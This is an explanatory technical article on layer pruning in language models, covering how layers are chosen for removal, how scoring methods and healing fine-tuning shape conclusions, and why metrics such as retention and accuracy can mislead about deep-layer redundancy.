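# How test choice and post-pruning fine-tuning shape conclusions about what language model layers do

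## How are layers removed from a language model, and how is the result tested?

Layer pruning means deleting whole layers from a trained language model and connecting the ones that remain. Engineers do it to save money, because a model with fewer layers uses less memory and produces text faster on ordinary hardware. Researchers also use it as an experiment. If a model answers questions just as well without its twentieth layer, that looks like evidence about what that layer does. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted up to about half the layers of one large model before its multiple-choice scores collapsed, but any pruning made the same model worse at grade-school arithmetic problems. The apparent result of such an experiment therefore depends heavily on the test and on what happens to the model between the deletion and the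 test.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers. The models that Gromov and colleagues pruned have 32 to 80 layers. "Layer" here means one full block of the transformer, the standard design for language models. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, a small neural network that transforms each token position separately.

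### What the next layer receives after a deletion

At every token position the model carries a long list of numbers, a vector, from the bottom of the stack to the top. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It computes a change and adds it:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ, and f is that layer's computation, which has its own weights. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the original input vector plus every layer's contribution, and the model computes its prediction from that sum.

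Now delete layer 9. In the intact model, the vector that leaves layer 10 is

x(9) + f₉(x(9)) + f₁₀( x(9) + f₉(x(9)) )

and in the pruned model it is

x(9) + f₁₀(x(9))

Deleting layer 9 removes its contribution from the sum. It also changes the input of layer 10, which now receives the vector that layer 9 used to receive. Layer 10 was not trained on such inputs. Its contribution changes too, which alters the input of layer 11, and the error spreads through the remaining layers. Gromov and colleagues conclude that deleting a shallow layer should do more harm than deleting a deep one, because more layers come after it. They also expect little harm where f₉(x(9)) is small compared with x(9), since layer 10 then receives almost what it received before.

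Removing layers is easy in code. The experimenter deletes entries from the model's list of layers, and the remaining layers still fit together because every layer takes in and outputs vectors of the same length.

### Choosing the layers

There are 10,518,300 ways to pick eight layers out of 32. Nobody tests them all, so most methods rely on some cheaper signal.

Gromov and colleagues look for a run of n neighbouring layers whose output points in almost the same direction as its input. They pass sample text through the intact model, record the vectors, and compute the angular distance

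d(x(ℓ), x(ℓ+n)) = (1/π) · arccos[ x(ℓ)·x(ℓ+n) / (‖x(ℓ)‖ ‖x(ℓ+n)‖) ]

The fraction in the brackets is the cosine of the angle between the vector entering layer ℓ and the vector entering layer ℓ+n. Taking the arccosine and dividing by π gives a distance between 0 (same direction) and 1 (opposite directions), so a cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.14. The method uses only the last token of each text, because that is the only position that depends on the whole sequence, and averages the distance over many texts. The block of n layers with the smallest average distance is then removed.

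Block Influence (BI), which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ShortGPT*, applies nearly the same idea to one layer at a time:

BI(ℓ) = 1 − average of [ x(ℓ)·x(ℓ+1) / (‖x(ℓ)‖ ‖x(ℓ+1)‖) ]

Men and colleagues take this average over all token positions in a calibration set of unlabelled sample texts. They rank the layers by this score and delete the lowest-scoring ones, which need not be adjacent.

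Both formulas measure how far a layer turns the vector, but not what later layers do with the change, so a small turn could still carry information that a later computation depends on. Deep layers are also likely to score low whatever they compute. In the usual transformer design, as Men and colleagues show for a randomly initialised model, the residual stream grows longer with depth while each layer's addition stays about the same size. Adding a vector of length 1 can turn a vector of length 5 by at most 11.5 degrees, and one of length 10 by at most 5.7 degrees. The proof by Men and colleagues does not cover trained models, though they observe the same rise in similarity in them.

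Reverse-order pruning needs no measurement at all. The experimenter deletes layers from the deep end backwards. Versions differ on the very last layer: Gromov and colleagues spare it, so that pruning eight layers from a 32-layer model removes layers 24 to 31 and keeps layer 32, whereas Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, cut the final layers outright and then fine-tune. The difference matters if no training follows. Men and colleagues deleted only the last layer of Llama-2-7B and saw perplexity rise from 7.60 to 13.37. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text; a value of 10 means that it is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.)

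Greedy search drops the indirect signals and tests actual pruned models. In the version that Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe in *TELL-TALE*, the target is accuracy on a particular benchmark, that is, a standard set of test questions:

1. Delete each layer in turn from the current model and measure the accuracy of each resulting model on a validation set of 500 to 1,500 questions.
2. Make permanent the deletion that leaves the highest accuracy.
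3. Repeat with the shortened model, until accuracy falls more than 8% below that of the intact model.

Removing eight of 32 layers this way takes 228 evaluations. The search cannot undo an early deletion, and its result is fitted to one benchmark, so a layer it discards based on a school science test may matter a great deal for writing code. Still, the choice of signal makes a large difference. When Naim and colleagues used cosine similarity to guide the same search, deleting just two layers lowered a Llama model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 79.5% to 58.5%.

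### One layer or a quarter of the model

The term "layer pruning" covers two kinds of experiment. In single-layer removal, researchers delete one layer from the intact model, test the model, put the layer back and repeat with the next layer, which produces a curve with one point per layer. In compression studies, they delete many layers at once, commonly about a quarter, such as eight of 32 or ten of 40.

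The curve is a poor guide to which layers to remove together. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of four models into small groups, mostly of two layers each, and tested every possible combination of removals up to a limit, about 53,000 pruned models in all. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, the gap between the actual damage and the sum of the individual damages averaged 21% of the damage when two groups were removed and 50% when six were. Except for a few critical groups, mostly among the early layers, removing two nearby groups together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. As a result, removing the four groups (eight layers) with the smallest individual damage gave a perplexity 33% above that of the best possible choice on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma-3-4B.

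The best set of layers to remove also depended on how the model was repaired afterwards. When Su and colleagues filled each gap with a fitted linear map, a repair that needs no training, the best set shifted from scattered layers towards one contiguous block. Removing single layers is still useful for finding out what kinds of failure result. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* and call it "diagnostic rather than predictive".

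### Two ways to score the same question

Take a question in the style of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects:

Which gas do green plants take from the air for photosynthesis? A. oxygen, B. carbon dioxide, C. nitrogen, D. helium. Answer:

Under likelihood scoring, the test software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D as the next token, without having the model write an answer. It counts the question as correct if B, the right answer, has the highest probability of the four. In an invented example, the intact model gives B a probability of 0.85, while a pruned model gives A 0.02, B 0.03, C 0.01 and D 0.01, and spreads the other 0.93 over tokens that aren't answer options. B still has the highest probability of the four in the pruned model, so the test counts both models as correct.

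Generation scoring tests the text the model produces. In the simplest setting, the software repeatedly appends the most probable next token to the text until it reaches a stopping point, then extracts an answer and compares it with the correct one. The intact model writes "B" and passes. The pruned model starts with one of its non-answer tokens, perhaps produces "The answer is the answer is the answer is", and fails, even though its ranking of the four options is the same in both tests.

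In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers by index and scored the same MMLU questions by the likelihood of the options, by the token-by-token likelihood of a continuation (where a candidate might be the words "carbon dioxide" instead of the letter B), and by free generation up to a final answer. Naim and colleagues also report both a likelihood score and a score on written answers. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) takes individual questions that the intact model gets right under both methods and counts how many the pruned model gets right only when the candidates are supplied.

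Some tests permit only one scoring method in practice. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, requires a worked solution ending in a number. HumanEval+ requires a program, which the testing software then runs. HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible ending for a passage, is normally scored using likelihoods. HellaSwag and GSM8K therefore differ in both subject matter and scoring method, and either could explain a gap between their scores.

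Likelihood scoring has a further weakness on yes/no questions. Su and colleagues found that pruning can shift a model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no". This shift moved scores on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, by 20 points or more independently of the other tasks, so they report BoolQ separately.

### Retention, and why it misleads near chance

Studies that compare several models and tests usually report retention, which is the pruned model's score divided by the unpruned model's score on the same test. If pruning lowers a score from 80% to 72%, retention is 90%.

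The trouble starts when guessing earns points. On a four-option test, a model that picks at random gets 25%. Let the unpruned model score 65% and the pruned one 25%. Retention is 25/65, or 38%, which sounds like a badly damaged model with something left. In fact nothing measurable is left, because a model with no ability at all would have scored the same. Subtracting the chance level from both scores gives the more honest figure:

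(25 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 0

Such cases occur in published tables. Lu and colleagues removed 25% of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 67.9% on MMLU when intact, and fine-tuned the result. The model scored 63.4% (93% retention) when the layers were chosen in reverse order. When they were chosen by BI, it scored 24.2% (36% retention), slightly below random guessing. Men and colleagues list a similar case for LLM-Pruner, a method that removes structures smaller than a layer. Llama-2-7B fell from 45.39% to 23.33% on MMLU (51% retention), also below chance. For a given score after pruning, retention is higher when the original model is weaker.

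The chance level also differs between tests. It is 50% where there are two options, and close to zero where the model must write out a number or a working program. The same retention therefore reflects different amounts of damage on tests with different chance levels. A fall from 65% to 52% is 80% retention on both a four-option test and GSM8K, but chance on the four-option test is 25%, so the model keeps only 27 of its original 40 points above chance, or about 68%. Any claim that pruning harms multiple-choice ability less than generation has to account for how correct guesses raise retention on multiple-choice tests.

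An average across tests can hide a large drop on one of them. Men and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B retained an average of 86% of its performance across 13 benchmarks after they deleted 27% of the model, but its score on the summarisation test XSum fell from 19.40 to 0.67.

### Healing, LoRA and QLoRA

In many pruning studies, researchers train the shortened model for a while after deleting layers so that the remaining layers can adjust to their new inputs. Gromov and colleagues named this step healing. It is brief by the standards of the field (they used 5,000 training steps on ordinary web text), and the text and training method vary from study to study. Shrestha and colleagues, for instance, train the pruned model on self-generated responses (SGR), which are the unpruned model's answers to a set of prompts.

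LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for such training. It freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones. The added weights form pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is added to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a typical pair holds about 3% as many numbers as the original.

QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights at lower precision, usually 4 bits per number. This saves memory, which let Gromov and colleagues run each experiment, including those on a model with 70 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. Healed models have usually had only a small part of their capacity retrained, so a failure to recover under LoRA or QLoRA may reflect the training method as well as the missing layers.

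### Three claims behind the word "redundant"

Papers on pruning often call the deleted layers redundant. The word can express three claims, and the experiments above do not support them equally.

Calling a layer redundant can mean that deleting it, with no further training or other changes, leaves the test score about the same. Single-layer removal measures this directly. The claim is always relative to a particular test, scoring method, and set of other layers already removed. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports that changing the calibration text and selection objective changes which layers a method picks, and concludes that redundancy is not an intrinsic property of the network.

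A removed layer may be replaceable through further training, in which case the test score drops when the layer is deleted and recovers after healing (fine-tuning the pruned model). The healed model has fewer layers than the original, and its remaining weights have also changed. A recovered score therefore shows that the shorter network can be trained to pass the test, but not whether the original model relied on the removed layer to pass it.

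By far the strongest claim is that the layer is unused in the intact model, so that its contribution to the residual stream changes no prediction. If this were true, the layer would be dispensable on every test. Maintaining performance on one test without the layer does not establish this, because the test may not depend on what the layer does, or other layers may compensate for its removal. Similarity scores do not establish it either. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared ways of choosing a single layer to delete from Qwen3-8B. Deleting layer 7, chosen by a measure of how similar the layers' representations are, raised perplexity by 9.6%. Deleting layer 17, chosen by a test that swaps the positions of two layers and measures how much the model's predictions change, raised it by 2.5%.

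Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. A layer may be in constant use in the intact model and still be replaceable after further training, if the remaining layers can learn to perform its function.

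## Why did question-answering scores make deep layers look redundant?

The belief that deep layers are largely redundant goes back mainly to two papers from March 2024, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by Gromov and colleagues and *ShortGPT* by Men and colleagues. Both teams deleted a quarter or more of a model's layers, mostly deep ones, and found that its MMLU score hardly changed. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, still lists both among the studies that report more redundancy in the middle-to-late layers of language models.

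Gromov and colleagues wanted to find out where a model stores its knowledge. They reasoned that if a model answers factual questions equally well without a layer, it does not need that layer's weights to store the facts. When the deep layers proved dispensable by this test, they offered two explanations. Either current training methods make poor use of the deep layers, or the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. In both explanations, they used question answering to measure what a layer contributes.

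### Steady MMLU scores, then a sudden collapse

Gromov and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, from Phi-2 with 2.7 billion parameters to Llama-2-70B. For each model, they removed larger and larger blocks of layers, choosing each block by angular distance. They then healed the shortened model with QLoRA on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Healing took 5,000 steps of 16 sequences each, which is 164 million tokens for the smaller models and 328 million for those with 13 billion parameters or more. Llama 2 was originally trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing added less than 0.02%. The trainable LoRA weights were only in the MLP layers.

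The main test was MMLU, with five answered example questions in the prompt. As the researchers removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The amount of pruning possible before this drop varied widely between models. The layer counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Layers in the intact model | Share removed when MMLU falls to chance | Approximate number of layers |
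|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 45–55% | 14–18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 45–55% | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 45–55% | 36–44 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 20% | 6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40 | 20% | 8 |

The often-repeated figure of "up to half the layers" therefore describes Llama-2. Removing about six layers from Qwen 7B eliminated all its measurable MMLU ability, even with healing. Gromov and colleagues connect this with Qwen's unusual angular distances. In most of the models, the deep layers except the very last changed the vector least, but Qwen also had isolated patches of high similarity among its shallow layers.

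BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, gave curves of the same shape, with accuracy collapsing once 20% to 55% of layers were removed, depending on the model. Healing mattered more on BoolQ than on MMLU.

Several checks support the basic result. On Llama-2-13B, changing the number or order of the example questions, or the random seed used in healing, made little difference. On Llama-2-7B, Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting random layers and deleting shallow layers. Both gave lower MMLU scores than deleting the block with the smallest angular distance, so the result is evidence about the deep layers in particular. After healing, even the crude method of cutting the deepest layers except the last did about as well as choosing by similarity.

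### Next-token loss tells a different story

A language model's training objective is to predict the next token, and the standard measure of how badly it does so is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −average of ln p(correct next token)

Perplexity is e raised to this loss. Gromov and colleagues measured the loss on 60,000 C4 sequences that they had not used for healing. To compare models with different vocabularies, they divided it by ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A model that guesses blindly, giving every token equal probability, has a loss of ln V (about 10.4 for Llama-2 and 11.9 for Qwen) and therefore a normalised loss of 1.

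Without healing, the loss also had a sharp transition. Healing removed it, and the loss then rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to the share of layers removed, even at the pruning fractions where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

The model's predictions of ordinary text get worse with each block of layers removed, even while its MMLU score stays flat. When the MMLU score collapses to chance, those predictions get only slightly worse than they were one step earlier, so someone looking only at the loss on ordinary text would miss the collapse.

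Likelihood scoring partly explains the flat region, because it registers damage only when a wrong letter becomes more likely than the right one. It does not explain why accuracy then collapses suddenly. The right letter's lead varies from question to question, so if damage only shrank those leads, accuracy should decline gradually. Something that many questions depend on seems to break at once. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in the loss but not the one in accuracy. The choice of healing data is probably part of the reason. Healing trains the model to lower its loss on C4, and the loss test uses the same kind of web text. Very little of that text involves answering exam questions by letter, so a model could lose that skill entirely with little effect on its average loss.

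The healing settings also affected the two measures differently. Gromov and colleagues started with a LoRA rank of 64 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices, which sets how much the added weights can change). Where this made a model clearly worse than no healing, they tried other ranks and kept the one with the best MMLU accuracy. They chose rank 2 for Llama-2-7B, 4 for Mistral 7B and 8 for Llama-2-70B. On Mistral 7B, lower ranks raised MMLU accuracy but worsened the loss on C4. Gromov and colleagues suspect that the higher ranks overfit to C4, whose quality is probably lower than that of the models' original training text. The curves kept their general shape across these changes, but the reported healing results for three of the seven models use ranks chosen for MMLU accuracy.

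Men and colleagues found an even starker gap without any healing. They took a version of Llama-2-7B with compressed weights and deleted layers in order of their BI scores:

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
| 29 | 9.44 | 42.31 |
| 27 | 11.42 | 43.17 |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.68 |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35 |

Removing nine layers raised perplexity to about five times its original value, yet the MMLU score rose slightly. Those layers helped the model predict text, even though it did just as well on MMLU without them.

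### ShortGPT on chosen answers and written ones

The main experiments in *ShortGPT* used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 and Baichuan2, a model family trained mainly on Chinese. Men and colleagues deleted nine of the 32 layers in each 7B model and ten of the 40 in each 13B model, with no fine-tuning. In every model, the layers with the lowest BI scores were consecutive and near the end, although the method did not require them to be consecutive. In Llama-2-7B, they were the 22nd to the 30th layers. For both Llama-2 models, calibrating on MMLU instead of books led to the same selection.

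Men and colleagues report that, across 11 multiple-choice tests, Llama-2-7B kept 87.5% of its performance after pruning, Llama-2-13B 91.6%, Baichuan2-7B 86.6% and Baichuan2-13B 87.8%. The common summary that a model can lose a quarter of its layers and keep about 90% of its performance comes from these results. The version of the paper published in July 2025 reports separately on three tests in which the model writes its answer: the summarisation test XSum, which the 2024 version already included, and two new ones, GSM8K and StrategyQA. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that take several steps of inference.

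| Test | Llama-2-7B, intact → pruned | Retention | Llama-2-13B, intact → pruned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (chosen) | 45.39 → 43.96 | 97% | 55.00 → 54.69 | 99% |
| HellaSwag (chosen) | 71.26 → 53.02 | 74% | 74.78 → 66.64 | 89% |
| XSum (written) | 18.54 → 11.13 | 60% | 22.19 → 17.59 | 79% |
| StrategyQA (written) | 51.53 → 30.26 | 59% | 63.58 → 46.00 | 72% |
| GSM8K (written) | 15.69 → 1.60 | 10% | 28.89 → 2.35 | 8% |

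Average retention on the three written tests was 50.1% for the 7B model and 57.5% for the 13B model. The GSM8K scores are close to zero. Guessing between yes and no on StrategyQA should score about 50%, so a model at 30% was probably often failing to produce a usable answer.

Men and colleagues report two scores inconsistently. They give the pruned 13B model's MMLU score as 52.2 in the introduction but 54.69 in the results table. They also give the pruned 7B model's XSum score as 0.67 in the 2024 version, the figure quoted earlier, but 11.13 in the published version. They removed the same nine layers both times, and the intact model's score also changed, from 19.40 to 18.54, which suggests they ran the test differently. The collapse on GSM8K is therefore much better evidence of damage to written answers than the earlier XSum figure.

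The multiple-choice average is also misleading because the intact model scored no better than chance on some of the tests. CMNLI, a Chinese test of whether one sentence follows from another, has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. Llama-2-7B scored 32.99% before pruning and 32.95% after, which counts as almost perfect retention even though the intact model showed no ability on the test. The same problem affects the claim that layer redundancy is universal across current language models, which Men and colleagues base on two non-transformer models, Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-7B. Mamba kept 90% of its average score with a quarter of its parameters removed, but the intact model was already near the 25% chance level on four four-option tests, scoring 26.29% on MMLU and about 25% on the other three. RWKV, which started with somewhat higher scores, kept 71%.

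Men and colleagues also tried to repair a pruned Llama-2-7B by replacing the deleted layers with small MLPs and training the resulting model on 50 billion tokens. Its multiple-choice average rose from 43.9% to 45.9%, still below the intact model's 50.2%.

ShortGPT attributes the poor results on written answers to accumulated errors. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so an early mistake can throw off everything that follows. To address this, the paper introduces ShortGPT-gen, in which prompt tokens skip the low-BI layers and generated tokens pass through every layer. Because the prompt tokens have no outputs from the skipped layers, attention in those layers uses the vectors from the last layer the prompt tokens did pass through.

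This brought GSM8K scores back up to 14.71% on Llama-2-7B and 26.91% on the 13B model, and raised average retention on tests that require written answers to 91.6% and 97.1%, respectively. The model is no smaller, since it still needs every layer, but the result shows that Llama-2 needs its deep layers to write the solution to a maths problem, though it can read the problem almost as well without them.

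The recovery in GSM8K scores under ShortGPT-gen does not show that accumulated errors caused the loss. ShortGPT-gen runs every layer on the tokens the model writes, so it also restores any calculation the deep layers perform at each step of the solution. It would therefore restore GSM8K scores even if the deep layers did arithmetic and had nothing to do with accumulating errors. Model size also does not protect against the damage in the way Men and colleagues first suspected. The 13B model retained more of its performance than the 7B model on XSum and StrategyQA, but slightly less on GSM8K.

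### Reasoning or long answers?

Gromov and colleagues faced a related puzzle. Pruning made their models worse at predicting text, so performance on some task should fall even if MMLU scores did not. They considered two possibilities.

- **The reasoning hypothesis.** Deep layers are not essential for storing knowledge, but they help with more complicated computations, such as reasoning.
- **The long-answer hypothesis.** Deep layers matter when the model has to generate many tokens before it answers, as it does when it writes out a chain of thought (its intermediate reasoning steps).

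They tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, on HellaSwag and on a version of MMLU in which the model writes a chain of thought before it gives its answer. They pruned by angular distance, as in the main experiment. The hypotheses make different predictions:

| Test | If deep layers serve reasoning | If deep layers serve long answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | falls | falls | falls with any amount of pruning |
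| HellaSwag | falls | holds | falls with any amount of pruning |
| Chain-of-thought MMLU | holds | falls | stays roughly flat, like ordinary MMLU |

The results in every row match the reasoning hypothesis, which Gromov and colleagues preferred, though they call the results only initial evidence. Song and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues later removed one layer at a time and also found sharp drops in GSM8K scores.

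HellaSwag scores fell at once even though the test is four-option multiple choice, while chain-of-thought MMLU scores held even though that test requires a written answer. This rules out explaining the earlier results by saying that pruned models can still choose answers but can no longer write them. Men and colleagues' table shows half of this pattern, the drop on HellaSwag. Their pruned Llama-2-7B kept 97% of its MMLU score but only 74% of its HellaSwag score, although both tests had four options.

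Gromov and colleagues also conclude from the flat chain-of-thought curve that prediction errors do not build up enough over a long answer to hurt question answering. This seems to conflict with Men and colleagues' explanation, which relies on accumulated errors. But the two experiments are hard to compare because Gromov and colleagues healed a 70B model, while Men and colleagues left 7B and 13B models unhealed. Errors might well accumulate in a model that was not retrained to work without its missing layers, but hardly at all in a larger one that was.

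Both hypotheses predict the fall in GSM8K scores, so only HellaSwag and chain-of-thought MMLU can help distinguish them. Neither test separates the hypotheses as clearly as the table suggests.

The intact model's low score weakens chain-of-thought MMLU as a test. Llama-2-70B scored about 69% when it answered directly but about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning first, a drop that Gromov and colleagues note agrees with some earlier work. Since chance is 25%, the model had about 18 points to lose instead of 44. More importantly, the written reasoning was not helping, perhaps because it led the model astray or because the software often failed to find a final answer in the text. Either way, a flat curve shows only that pruning did not make an unhelpful chain of thought worse. Testing the long-answer hypothesis requires knowledge questions that the intact model answers better when it writes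 out its steps, so that pruning could remove that advantage.

HellaSwag, for its part, may not measure reasoning in the sense that GSM8K does. Picking the most plausible ending for a passage is close to what the model does when it predicts ordinary text. The standard scoring method brings the two closer still. On MMLU, the software compares the probabilities of four letters at a single position. On HellaSwag, it compares the probabilities of four whole endings, each of which is a sum over many tokens:

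ln P(ending) = ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)

If pruning lowers the probabilities of all four answer letters on MMLU by the same factor, their ranking stays the same. The tokens in HellaSwag endings appear in different contexts, so errors in their probabilities may not cancel. Gromov and colleagues observe that HellaSwag and GSM8K scores decline as the loss worsens. HellaSwag scores might therefore fall simply because the pruned model predicts text less accurately, not because deep layers have a special role in reasoning.

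## Does a layer look as important when only the scoring method changes?

HellaSwag and GSM8K differ in both subject matter and scoring method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of scoring. Song and colleagues changed only the scoring. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers), then tested each shortened model on the same MMLU questions by option likelihood, continuation likelihood and free generation.

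### The same questions under three scoring methods

Under both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was deleted. Deleting any single middle or deep layer made little difference. When the models had to write their answers, deleting middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops in both models. Song and colleagues plot the MMLU drops layer by layer but don't give the numbers, so the location of the drops is clearer than their size.

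Their abstract summarises the likelihood result as "pruning most layers preserves performance". The experiment deletes one layer at a time, so this means that most layers are dispensable individually, not that they can all be removed together.

Deep layers also look dispensable under the continuation method, which scores the words of the answer instead of a letter, so the letters are unlikely to be the cause. In both methods, the software supplies the candidate text, so the model never has to continue from words it generated itself.

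Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates how fragile a pruned model is, which follows fairly directly from the curves. They also conclude that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the whole depth of the network. This second conclusion is a claim about what the layers do, and generation accuracy can drop for other reasons.

### A wrong answer or no answer

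To score a written response, the software must first find an answer in it. Generation accuracy is therefore a product:

accuracy = (share of responses with a readable answer) × (share of those answers that are right)

Suppose that the intact model gives a readable answer 98% of the time and is right in 66% of those cases, which makes its accuracy 65%. After the deletion of layer 20, only 60% of its responses contain a readable answer, but it is still right in 66% of them. Accuracy falls to 40%. A model that still gave readable answers 98% of the time but was right in only 40% of them would land at almost the same point on the curve. The first model mostly has a formatting problem, and the second has lost the ability to find the right answer. (Even this split is imperfect, because the questions that still get a readable answer may be the easier ones.)

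Song and colleagues do not separate the two cases. They do not describe how the software extracted answers or report how many responses contained no answer, and they include no control for formatting. They also report no error bars or repeated runs, but this matters less because the full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so an accuracy near 65% would have a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points. Formatting failures are systematic, so a larger test would not average them out.

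The two kinds of curve also have different floors, about 25% for likelihood scoring and zero for written answers. Starting from 65%, a likelihood score can drop by at most about 40 points and a written-answer score by 65, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable. But the floor cannot explain the whole disagreement, because it limits a likelihood score only near 25%, and the likelihood curves stay near the intact model's accuracy for most layers.

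Counting unfinished responses separately would help, and *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) does this for a harder test. The experiment used 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 2,048 responses to each. With 30% of the layers removed from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 93% of its responses did not end normally. With 50% removed, that share fell to 55%, but only two of the 27,941 responses that did end normally were right. Accuracy was below 0.4% in both cases, so accuracy alone would not show that finished but wrong responses rose from about 7% to about 45% of the total.

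Without such a count, Song and colleagues' MMLU curves show that individual middle and deep layers are needed to write a correct, readable answer, which matters to anyone who wants to use the pruned model. But the curves do not establish whether those layers supply knowledge, reasoning, or the ability to state an answer in the expected form. The likelihood results are evidence against a simple loss of knowledge, since the models could still pick the right option.

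### When right and wrong answers cancel out

Likelihood accuracy can also be misleading in the other direction, by making a deletion look harmless when it has changed many answers. Take 100 questions, of which the intact model gets 60 right. Someone deletes a layer and tests the model again:

| | Right after deletion | Wrong after deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 50 | 10 | 60 |
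| Wrong before | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is 60% both times, and retention is 100%. Yet 20 answers have changed between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call such changes flips. They express them as a percentage of all questions, so the example has 20% flips. A change from one wrong answer to another does not count. When they dropped more and more of the last layers from Llama-2-13B, following the method of Gromov and colleagues, MMLU accuracy changed little but flips rose almost linearly, so the model was moving further from the original even where its accuracy stayed flat.

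The two kinds of flip nearly balance, even though a right answer on a four-option test can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. For the chat version of Llama-2-13B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.720 when the model was right and 0.435 when it was wrong. Because wrong answers have smaller margins, a small disturbance changes them more often.

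They tested this explanation on quantization, a form of compression that stores the weights with fewer bits. One 4-bit method changed 8.7% of that model's right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. If the model initially got half of 1,000 questions right, about 44 right answers would become wrong and about 85 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 85 landed on the correct option, as they would by chance, accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points. If half of them did, it would hardly move. Dutta and colleagues say the share is usually above a third because the model does not assign equal probability to the remaining options. Deleting layers also disturbs the probabilities, so the same explanation probably applies there too, but their margin analysis covers only quantized models.

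In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) counted the changes after actual layer pruning to investigate why a pruned Llama-2-7B scored higher than the intact model on some tests. RACE uses reading questions from English exams for Chinese pupils, and C3 is a reading test in Chinese. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Test | Right both times | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Wrong both times | Accuracy, intact → pruned | Flips |
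|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | 380 | 95 | 129 | 832 | 33.1% → 35.4% | 15.6% |
| RACE-High | 938 | 305 | 353 | 1,902 | 35.5% → 36.9% | 18.8% |
| C3 | 543 | 257 | 210 | 815 | 43.8% → 41.3% | 25.6% |

On RACE-High, accuracy rose by 1.4 points while nearly a fifth of the answers flipped. A gain was easier on this test because the intact model had answered 2,255 questions wrong and only 1,243 right, so more answers could improve than get worse. Chen and colleagues also found that the intact model had been less certain about the questions that flipped, and they suspect that many of the new right answers are lucky guesses.

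### Measuring the change directly

Chen and colleagues propose a score called stability to capture what accuracy misses:

stability = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(sᵢ)

Here uᵢ is 1 if answer i is right both times or wrong both times, and 0 if it flipped. sᵢ is the standard deviation of the perplexities that the intact model assigns to the candidate answers. It is large when the model assigns some candidates much lower perplexity than others, so a flip lowers stability more when the intact model was confident. The weighting can be very slight. On RACE-High, the average standard deviations are about 0.001, so every question has a weight of about 1.001 and stability is almost exactly 100% minus the percentage of flips.

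Deleting 24% of Llama-2-7B's parameters lowered its accuracy on MMLU, the test that made deep layers look redundant, only from 46.8% to 44.6%. But its stability was 80.1%, meaning that roughly a fifth of its answers flipped.

CMNLI, the Chinese inference test on which the intact Llama-2-7B scores no better than chance, gives a more extreme result. After pruning, accuracy went from 33.0% to 34.4%, but stability was only 38.7%. A model that always chose one of the three labels before pruning and always chose another afterward would score similarly. If the labels were equally common, a third of its answers would turn wrong, a third would turn right, and the rest would be wrong both times, for a stability of about 33%. When Chen and colleagues replaced the deleted layers with a small trained network, stability on CMNLI reached 100%, but accuracy was still 33.0%. High stability therefore shows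 that two models behave alike, but not that either can do the task.

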